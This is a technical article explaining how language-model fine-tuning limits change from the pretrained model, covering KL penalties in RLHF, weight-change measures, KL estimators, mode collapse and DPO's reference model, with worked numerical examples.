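# Minimal-change training: aligning a language model while altering the pretrained model as little as possible

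## What it means to change a model as little as possible

Language models are trained in several rounds. In pretraining, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge the finished system will have, but it continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later rounds (Lambert, 2026), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

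Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text to prompts paired with good replies, which the model learns to imitate. After SFT, the model behaves like an assistant.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is then used to improve the quality of the replies. People compare replies to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies score well under the reward model. The language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over replies to a prompt, is called the policy.

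During RLHF, developers usually keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, called the reference model, and measure how far the policy has moved from it. The reference model is most often the SFT model, as Lambert notes, not the base model.

Minimal-change training is a loose name for methods that aim to produce a wanted behaviour with as little change to the starting model as possible. Small changes may preserve what the model can already do, but they may also be easy to undo, so that a little further training brings the old behaviour back. Neither claim means much until "small" is defined, and researchers use at least four measures: the KL divergence of the outputs, the size of the weight change, its rank, and the number of weights that changed.

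### Distance between outputs

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ answering a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible replies. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's own replies, is the reverse KL. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the reference model's replies, is the forward KL.

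Suppose only two replies are possible. The reference model gives them equal probability, (0.5, 0.5), and training moves the policy to (0.9, 0.1). Then

$$\text{reverse KL} = 0.9 \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats},$$

$$\text{forward KL} = 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 \text{ nats}.$$

The gap widens as training goes on. At (0.99, 0.01) the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If the policy drops the second reply entirely, the reverse KL rises only to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while the forward KL becomes infinite. Forward KL grows steeply when the policy abandons replies that the reference model would have given. Reverse KL grows steeply when the policy starts giving replies that the reference model almost never gave. For example, moving from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.5, 0.5) gives a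 reverse KL of 2.76 nats but a forward KL of only 0.69. RLHF mostly uses reverse KL, which is convenient to estimate by sampling replies from the policy and comparing the two models' log-probabilities for them, but it penalizes lost variety fairly lightly.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) considers tasks where a reply either succeeds or fails. It shows that, among all policies that always succeed, the one with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model is the starting model restricted to its successful replies, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Suppose the starting model gives replies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only B and C are acceptable. The closest successful policy gives B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, and its reverse KL is 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives C also succeeds every time, but its reverse KL is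 1.61 nats.

In general, the smallest change that makes a model always succeed is $-\ln p$ nats, where $p$ is the probability that the starting model already succeeds. Making a behaviour certain takes a change of at least 0.69 nats if the starting model shows it half the time, and 6.9 nats if it shows it once in a thousand tries. So a behaviour requires only a small change, by this measure, if the starting model already produces it fairly often. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends toward such nearby solutions even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they recommend that designers of training methods aim for them deliberately.

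### Distance between weights

The remaining measures compare the model's weights before and after training, rather than its outputs. The size of the change is usually its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Rank is measured separately for each weight matrix. It is the number of linearly independent columns in the matrix of differences, so a rank-one change is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) sets a maximum rank before training. Researchers tend to report the number of weights changed as sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged.

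A change can easily be small by one of these measures and large by another. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix changes only 0.1% of the weights, but the change has the full rank of 1,000. Adding 0.01 to every entry changes all million weights, but the change has rank one.

The size of a weight change also doesn't determine how much the outputs change. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same, so the weight distance is positive while the KL is zero. Conversely, a small change to an important weight can do real damage. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added random noise to the weights of a network that played the video game Breakout. The network tolerated more noise when the noise mostly avoided the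 weights they had estimated to be important than when it fell on all weights equally. But their estimate was imperfect. Noise confined to weights estimated to be wholly irrelevant should have had no effect, yet it hurt the score about as much as noise that merely favoured unimportant weights.

In large language models, the two measures of change that differ most are the rank of the change and the number of weights changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training, and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. In the four models whose rank it reports, the changes still had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. In one comparison, a KL penalty, which keeps the model's outputs close to the original's, had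 little effect on how many weights changed: 69.8% stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

A weight can look unchanged after a step of reinforcement learning even though it received an update, so the natural reading that reinforcement learning touches only a small part of the network has not held up well. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with so few digits that small changes round away. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put the threshold at roughly 1/256 of a weight's magnitude, so a weight of 0.1 must move by about 0.0004 before the stored number changes. At a typical learning rate for this kind of training, a single step moves it by about 0.000003. They found that about 99% of weights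 looked identical from one step to the next, although about 99% had received a non-zero gradient, the signal that determines which way training moves them.

At higher numerical precision, far fewer weights stay unchanged. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in one reinforcement-learning run on a 30-billion-parameter model, only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same after an update when counted in a 32-bit format. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got models that performed identically but had almost no unchanged weights.

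Rounding is only part of the reason reinforcement learning appears to leave so many weights unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights in public models with a tolerance suited to bfloat16. They found 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Both groups use the same format, so the difference must come from how far the weights moved. The researchers also compared five training runs from one starting model and found that the visible changes fell in the same places more often than expected by chance, which rounding alone does not explain.

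How many weights change may depend less on the training method than on the data. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran SFT on correct replies sampled from the model itself, 91.2% of the weights stayed unchanged. In preference training on text unlike the model's own, the figure was about 7%. It is safer to conclude that training on replies that already have high probability under the model moves most weights very little than to conclude that it changes few weights.

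Exact rank is also fragile, because adding even slight random noise to a rank-one change gives it full rank. Rank is informative mainly when a method imposes it, as LoRA does. Shenfeld and colleagues favour KL over every weight measure they tried as a predictor of lost abilities, though *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation of 0.52.

### On which prompts, and from which model

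Unlike weight distance, which is a single number for the whole model, KL divergence is defined for each prompt, so any figure for a model is an average that depends heavily on which prompts were chosen. A policy that matches its reference model exactly on 99 prompts out of 100, and differs by 10 nats on the last, has an average KL divergence of 0.1 nats. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could produce a similar pattern, with close to no change on everyday questions and a very large change on the few prompts the training targeted.

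The KL is usually measured on prompts from the training task. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to continue passages from books in a given style, and averaged the KL over such passages. A low average doesn't limit how much the model's arithmetic or French may have changed, because training alters weights that the model uses for every task. Shenfeld and colleagues also measure the KL on the new task, explaining that a large model has too many prior abilities to test them all.

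The KL of a whole reply adds up over its tokens, so it also depends on the reply's length. A drift of 0.05 nats per token is hardly visible in any one word, but it comes to 10 nats over a reply of 200 tokens. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same unit, such as KL per token or KL per reply.

A training pipeline can keep each stage close to the one before it and still end up far from the pretrained model. If the reference model is the SFT model, a small KL shows only that the policy is close to the SFT model, which may already be far from the base model. KL is also not a true distance, so the KL between the base model and the final policy can exceed the sum of the steps. For example, if the base model gives a certain reply once in ten million tries, the SFT model once in a hundred, and the final policy once in ten, the reverse KL is about 0.11 nats for the step from base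 to SFT and 0.14 for the step from SFT to final policy. The reverse KL from base to final policy is 1.29 nats, about five times the sum of the two steps.

### Where the idea came from

The concern with staying close is older than chat assistants. It began with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network that learns task A and then task B to lose its skill at A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns B, a penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring:

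$$\text{quantity to minimise} = \text{error on task B} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2.$$

Here $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is the value it had after task A, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ (the weight's Fisher information) estimates how much task A depends on that weight. The method was expected to work because a large network can perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so a good solution for B probably exists near the solution for A. Minimal-change training still relies on this reasoning.

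"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested its method on recognising handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled, with a new shuffle for each task. Ordinary training lost the earlier tasks. Plain weight distance was a poor thing to minimise even in this early experiment, because penalising changes to all weights equally protected the earlier task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the new one. Only the version that penalised changes to each weight according to its importance to the earlier task managed both.

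In the same year, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) anchored a network's outputs rather than its weights. It borrowed from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward but is penalized for departing from a prior policy. The prior was a frozen copy of a network trained on melodies from 30,000 songs, and the reward came from hand-written rules of music theory that the researchers knew were incomplete. Training almost eliminated the network's habit of repeating notes, which had affected 63% of them, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A comparison network trained on the rules alone, with no anchor, drifted until the frozen copy assigned its notes little more probability than random ones.

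Ziegler and colleagues applied the same penalty to a language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, and replaced the hand-written rules with a reward learned from human comparisons. People preferred the continuations of a model tuned with 5,000 comparisons to those of the original model 86% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's replies varied, to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is accurate, and, in the style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Unlike the continual-learning work, they don't list preserving unrelated abilities as a reason. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, practitioners later observed that the same penalty also reduces forgetting.

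## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used to anchor a language model is still the standard one. In RLHF, the policy earns a reward for each reply and loses some of it for moving away from the reference model. For a given prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

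Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$, and the first term is the average score of the policy's own replies. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes distance from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, moving one nat away from the reference model improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

### The best policy under the penalty

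This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Both terms are averages over the policy's own replies, so they combine into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\, r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right].$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

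This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't sum to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

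The term $\beta \ln Z$ does not depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At $\beta = 1$, multiplying these probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$ gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing each result by their sum, 1.75, gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

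| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |

A policy that always gave C would earn 2 points, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be 3.00 nats. At $\beta = 1$ its objective would be −1.00, which is lower than both the unchanged reference model's (0.35) and the optimum (0.56).

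The odds between any two replies follow a simple rule, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(C)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} \times e^{(r(C) - r(A))/\beta}.$$

The reference model gives C once for every 14 times it gives A. If C's reward is two points higher than A's, the odds of C relative to A are multiplied by 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and by 55 at $\beta = 0.5$. Only differences in reward matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a published value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

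If the reference model gives a reply zero probability, the reply keeps zero probability however large its reward. Real language models give every token at least some probability, so no reply is impossible, but a rare reply needs a much higher reward than a common one to become equally likely. For a reply that starts at one in a trillion to become as likely as one that starts at one half, its reward must be higher by about $27\beta$. Reinforcement learning also has to sample a reply before it can reward it, which in practice rules out most replies this rare.

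If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then as $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the nearest successful policy that Shenfeld and colleagues describe.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring reply, unless several replies tie. They call this distribution collapse, and they point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, although nobody would want a model that could produce only one text.

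With the penalty, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the form of a Bayesian posterior, which is a prior multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence and then renormalised. The reference model is the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the likelihood. For example, if $\beta$ is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is inoffensive, then $e^{r(y)}$ is that probability, and $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the reference model's replies given that they are inoffensive.

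Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the three-reply example fit this reading without changing the optimum. The rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods become 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Halving $\beta$ squares each likelihood, which has the same effect as updating on the same evidence twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update, and a very weak one as treating the evidence as certain.

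Korbak and colleagues note that filtering a model's replies can produce this same distribution without reinforcement learning. Someone could sample replies from the reference model and keep every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As. The replies kept would follow the $\beta = 1$ optimum exactly without any change to the model's weights, though about three quarters of the samples would be discarded. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for "black-box" agents, whose weights are inaccessible.

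Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximising reward without a KL term makes the model degenerate, whereas generative distributional control matches a target distribution without reinforcement learning and gets comparable results. They conclude that matching a target distribution must be what makes RLHF work. This is a good argument for including the KL term, but it doesn't show that the target distribution is a good one. That depends on the reward and on $\beta$, and they concede that their view offers little help in choosing $\beta$.

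They also note that their account does not explain why average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL during RLHF. The closed form produces such a relation when changes are small. In the example, the reward gained over the reference model is between 0.87 and 0.98 times the square root of the KL at all three values of $\beta$. Doubling the gain therefore requires about four times the KL. But these figures describe the optimal policy at each $\beta$, and a real training run need not pass through those policies.

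### Estimating the penalty from samples

An exact calculation of the KL would need a sum over every possible reply, so training software estimates it from the replies that the policy samples. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which makes its log-ratio a sum:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

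where $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

Classic RLHF trains with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm and puts the penalty in the reward. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as subtracting $\beta$ times each token's log-ratio from that token's reward. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a reply has three tokens with log-ratios 0.2, −0.1 and 1.5, and the reward model's score of 1.0 is added at the last token. The token rewards are then −0.02, 0.01 and 0.85. The middle token earns a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does.

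This log-ratio is the simplest estimate of the KL, and practitioners call it K1. Two alternatives, K2 and K3, come from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token,

$$K1 = -\ln \rho, \qquad K2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln \rho)^2, \qquad K3 = \rho - 1 - \ln \rho.$$

K3 is attractive because it is much less noisy than K1 when the policy is close to the reference model. For example, if the reference model chooses between two tokens with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the policy has moved to (0.6, 0.4), the true KL is 0.020 nats. K1 gives 0.182 for one token and −0.223 for the other, while K3 gives 0.016 and 0.027. Both average to the true value. When the policy reaches (0.9, 0.1), the two estimates are about equally noisy.

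*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes GRPO's use of K3 to the estimator's low noise and the fact that it is never negative. GRPO is a successor to PPO that scores each reply relative to other replies to the same prompt, and it became popular for training models to reason. It also moves the penalty from the reward to the loss, which the training software differentiates to calculate how to change the weights.

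That move causes a problem, because an accurate estimate of the KL can still push the weights in the wrong direction. The KL is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the weights alters both the log-ratio of each reply and how often the policy gives that reply. Software that differentiates a sampled estimate captures only the change in the log-ratios. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the resulting gradient for K1 averages to zero, so a K1 penalty in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy. For K3, the average gradient is that of the forward KL instead of the intended reverse KL. K2 has the wrong average value but the right average gradient, a result that *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives.

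A forward-KL penalty leads to a different policy. Tang and Munos give its optimum as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-reply example at $\beta = 1$, this gives about (0.33, 0.22, 0.44), compared with (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) under the reverse KL. The best reply gets about twice the probability it has under the reverse KL, and B is less likely than A even though its reward is higher. According to Tang and Munos, when replies have many tokens, a token-by-token loss also leaves out the effect of each token on later ones, and the K3 version doesn't correspond to any standard divergence between whole replies.

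In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in practice by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They tried K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss, at four values of $\beta$.

| Estimate | Average value | Effect when differentiated in the loss | Training runs by Shah and colleagues |
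|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reverse KL | None on average, only noise | Stable in the reward, often unstable in the loss |
| K2 | Not the KL | Reduces the reverse KL | No runs |
| K3 | Reverse KL | Reduces the forward KL at each token | Partial or total collapse in the reward, stable in the loss |

K1 in the reward was the only one of their four settings with the correct gradient, and it also gave the best models. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, than it did with K3 in the loss. Llama's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to this kind of training, recommends K1 in the reward partly because of a large advantage on unfamiliar tasks. The recommendation is probably right, but Llama's small gain on the sciences makes the size of that advantage doubtful.

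A further error appears when the samples come from a slightly older version of the policy, as they do in most large training runs. Estimating an average under the current policy then requires weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO's KL term omits this weight. Their corrected method beat a strong GRPO variant by up to six percentage points on competition mathematics, but it also changed the clipping and updated the reference model during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the KL term alone.

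Even an incorrect KL penalty can stabilize training. When Shah and colleagues trained on samples from much older versions of the policy, runs without a penalty were unstable, but runs with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss were stable.

### Why PPO's clipping is no substitute

PPO has a separate mechanism for limiting change that is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. For each sampled token, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the version that generated the sample. The incentive to make a good token more likely disappears once this ratio rises above a limit such as 1.2, and the incentive to make a bad token less likely disappears once it falls below a limit such as 0.8.

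Clipping measures change from the policy that generated the current batch of samples, which is different for each batch. It therefore limits how far the policy moves per batch but not how far it moves in total. Even if clipping held every increase to 20%, a token's probability could rise from 0.001 to more than one half in 35 batches. Clipping also never pulls the policy back toward the reference model. In the three-reply example, a policy trained with clipping alone would still end up giving C every time, 3.00 nats from the reference model. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 1$, it would settle at 0.25 nats.

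Clipping has no effect in many runs. Lambert explains that PPO and GRPO often take only one training step per batch of samples, so the current policy is identical to the one that generated the samples and every ratio is exactly 1. The KL penalty is then the only restraint. The GRPO variant DAPO, however, takes 16 steps per batch. Training for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, used four passes over each batch for the models with 8 and 70 billion weights, but only one for the model with 405 billion, to keep training stable.

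### What the penalty does to diversity

Ziegler and colleagues hoped that the penalty would keep replies varied, and there is a simple reason to expect this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how spread out the policy's replies are, so the penalty rewards variety directly. The remaining term rewards replies to which the reference model assigns high probability. The same paper concludes that a policy with this penalty cannot collapse onto a few replies, since every reply that the reference model can give keeps some probability. This guarantee holds but is weak, because that probability can be tiny. In the three-reply example at $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives reply C 99.98% of the time and reply A about three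 times in a hundred million.

In practice, variety often falls. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers tends to raise the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt, while lowering the share that it solves at least once in many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to the reverse KL, which has a reputation for being "mode-seeking", meaning that it makes a model settle on one cluster of replies (a mode) and ignore the others. The reputation is well founded in some settings. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, considers a model that can imitate only one of several separate clusters. Such a model minimizes the reverse KL by choosing the largest cluster, and missing the others adds no further penalty.

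GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this intuition doesn't carry over to RLHF. A large language model can represent many clusters at once, and the penalty is only half of the objective. Training aims at $\pi^*$, so the variety of the trained policy depends on how varied $\pi^*$ is. Under common settings $\pi^*$ has almost no variety, so even a training algorithm that worked perfectly would produce a collapsed policy.

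GX-Chen and colleagues identify two causes, both of which follow from the odds rule. First, when $\beta$ is small, a tiny difference in reward produces an enormous difference in probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they give as an example of a low value, a lead of 0.01 points multiplies the odds by 22,000. Second, when rewards are equal, as they are for all correct answers to a mathematics problem, the odds between two replies stay exactly as they were in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution 30% of the time and another 0.3% of the time. However low $\beta$ goes, the penalty keeps the common solution a hundred times as likely as the rare one.

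Switching to a forward-KL penalty does not reliably help either. In the three-reply example at $\beta = 0.5$, the forward-KL optimum gives C 71% of the time, compared with 52% under the reverse KL. But at $\beta = 0.1$, the forward KL leaves 6% for A and B together, while the reverse KL leaves only 0.02%. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that the direction of the KL matters less than $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards, although forward KL seems safer when the penalty is very weak.

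Their argument is also hard to reconcile with *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training by Raheja and Pochhi (2026) that lists overly strong KL penalties as a cause of mode collapse. Raising $\beta$ moves the optimum back toward the reference model, so a strong penalty can produce a collapsed policy only if the reference model had already collapsed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to GX-Chen and colleagues' view. In its account, maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL term only opposes that pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, so that rare successes count for more.

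GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good replies that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good replies equally likely under $\pi^*$. By the odds rule, a solution that starts out a hundred times rarer than another needs a bonus of $\beta \ln 100$, about $4.6\beta$. They report more varied outputs with no loss of quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The extra variety requires a larger change from the reference model. In the example with two correct solutions, the nearest policy that always succeeds is 1.19 nats from the reference model, while one that gives both solutions equally often is 2.81 nats away.

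## Direct preference optimization and its reference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on people's comparisons of replies, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which gives the best policy for a known reward. DPO inverts this formula to find the reward under which a given policy would be best.

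### From the optimal policy to a loss

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

In the three-reply example at $\beta = 1$, the probability of reply C rises from 0.05 to 0.211 and that of reply A falls from 0.70 to 0.400, so their log-ratios are 1.44 and −0.56. Adding $\ln Z$, which is 0.56, recovers the original rewards of 2 and 0.

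For a real language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. Comparisons don't require it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, assumes that the chance of people preferring reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

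A lead of two points, for example, means that people choose the better reply 88% of the time. Both replies answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \ln Z$, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model. DPO trains the policy to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

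averaged over a dataset of preferred and rejected replies.

Here is the calculation for one pair at $\beta = 0.1$, with two policies that training might produce.

| | Log-probability of preferred reply | Log-probability of rejected reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −44 | −36 | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | −42 | −40 | 0.437 |
| Policy 2 | −49 | −47 | 0.437 |

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$. In policy 1, the preferred reply has gained 2 nats of log-probability relative to the reference model, and the rejected reply has lost 4. Multiplying the difference of 6 nats by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.6, so the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.6) \approx 0.437$.

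Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred reply up and that of the rejected reply down, with a weight that shrinks as the model comes to favor the preferred reply more strongly than the reference model does. For this pair the weight is $0.5\beta$ at the start and $0.35\beta$ under policy 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### What the reference model does

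The quantity $\beta \ln (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called the implicit reward. It is zero for any reply whose probability has not changed from the reference model, however likely that reply was to begin with. DPO therefore rewards change relative to the reference model, and the trained policy can still give the rejected reply a higher probability than the preferred one. In the table, the reference model makes the rejected reply about 3,000 times as likely as the preferred one. Policy 1 still makes it seven times as likely, although its implicit rewards already rank the pair correctly. Such misrankings are common in practice. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that after DPO the preferred reply had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

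DPO measures a reply's reward relative to the reference model, so the reference model should resemble the model that wrote the replies. Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model when the comparisons are between its own samples. If the replies came from elsewhere and no SFT model is available, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred replies and use that as the reference.

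### Why the anchor is weaker than a penalty

RLHF estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own samples, so the penalty will eventually count against any strange new reply that the policy starts giving. The DPO loss depends only on replies in the dataset, usually two per prompt. In the table, policies 1 and 2 have the same loss, but policy 2 is only 1/148 as likely as the reference model to give the preferred reply. The lost probability has gone to other replies, and the loss is the same whichever replies gained it.

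*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives a minimal example with three possible replies, A, B and C, and a dataset of two judgements, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. A policy that splits its replies evenly between A and B minimises the DPO loss. So does a policy that almost always gives C, which is in neither comparison, as long as A and B stay equally likely.

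The weakness appears in the mathematics as well as in small examples. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the replies in the dataset. Under that objective, if some unrated reply has at least as high a reward as the rated ones, the best policy gives every rated reply at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability. A model that minimises the DPO loss may therefore stay close to the reference model on all replies or on almost none.

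Sampling matters for the same reason. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues on the data needed to guarantee a good result. DPO needs data that covers the replies of every policy training might reach, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs data that covers only the best policy's replies.

The loss also never reaches zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, predicting a choice with 99% confidence takes a gap of 46 nats between the two log-ratios, and a wider gap lowers the loss even more. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, replaces the logarithm with a squared error around a fixed target. In a common version the target is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 nats at the same $\beta$, and widening the gap beyond that raises the loss.

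### When preferred replies become less likely

During DPO, the probability of the preferred replies often falls. Pipano and colleagues tracked this for each reply while training Llama-3-8B to summarise Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that became less probable during the first pass over the data, 99.6% continued to become less probable in each of the next three passes.

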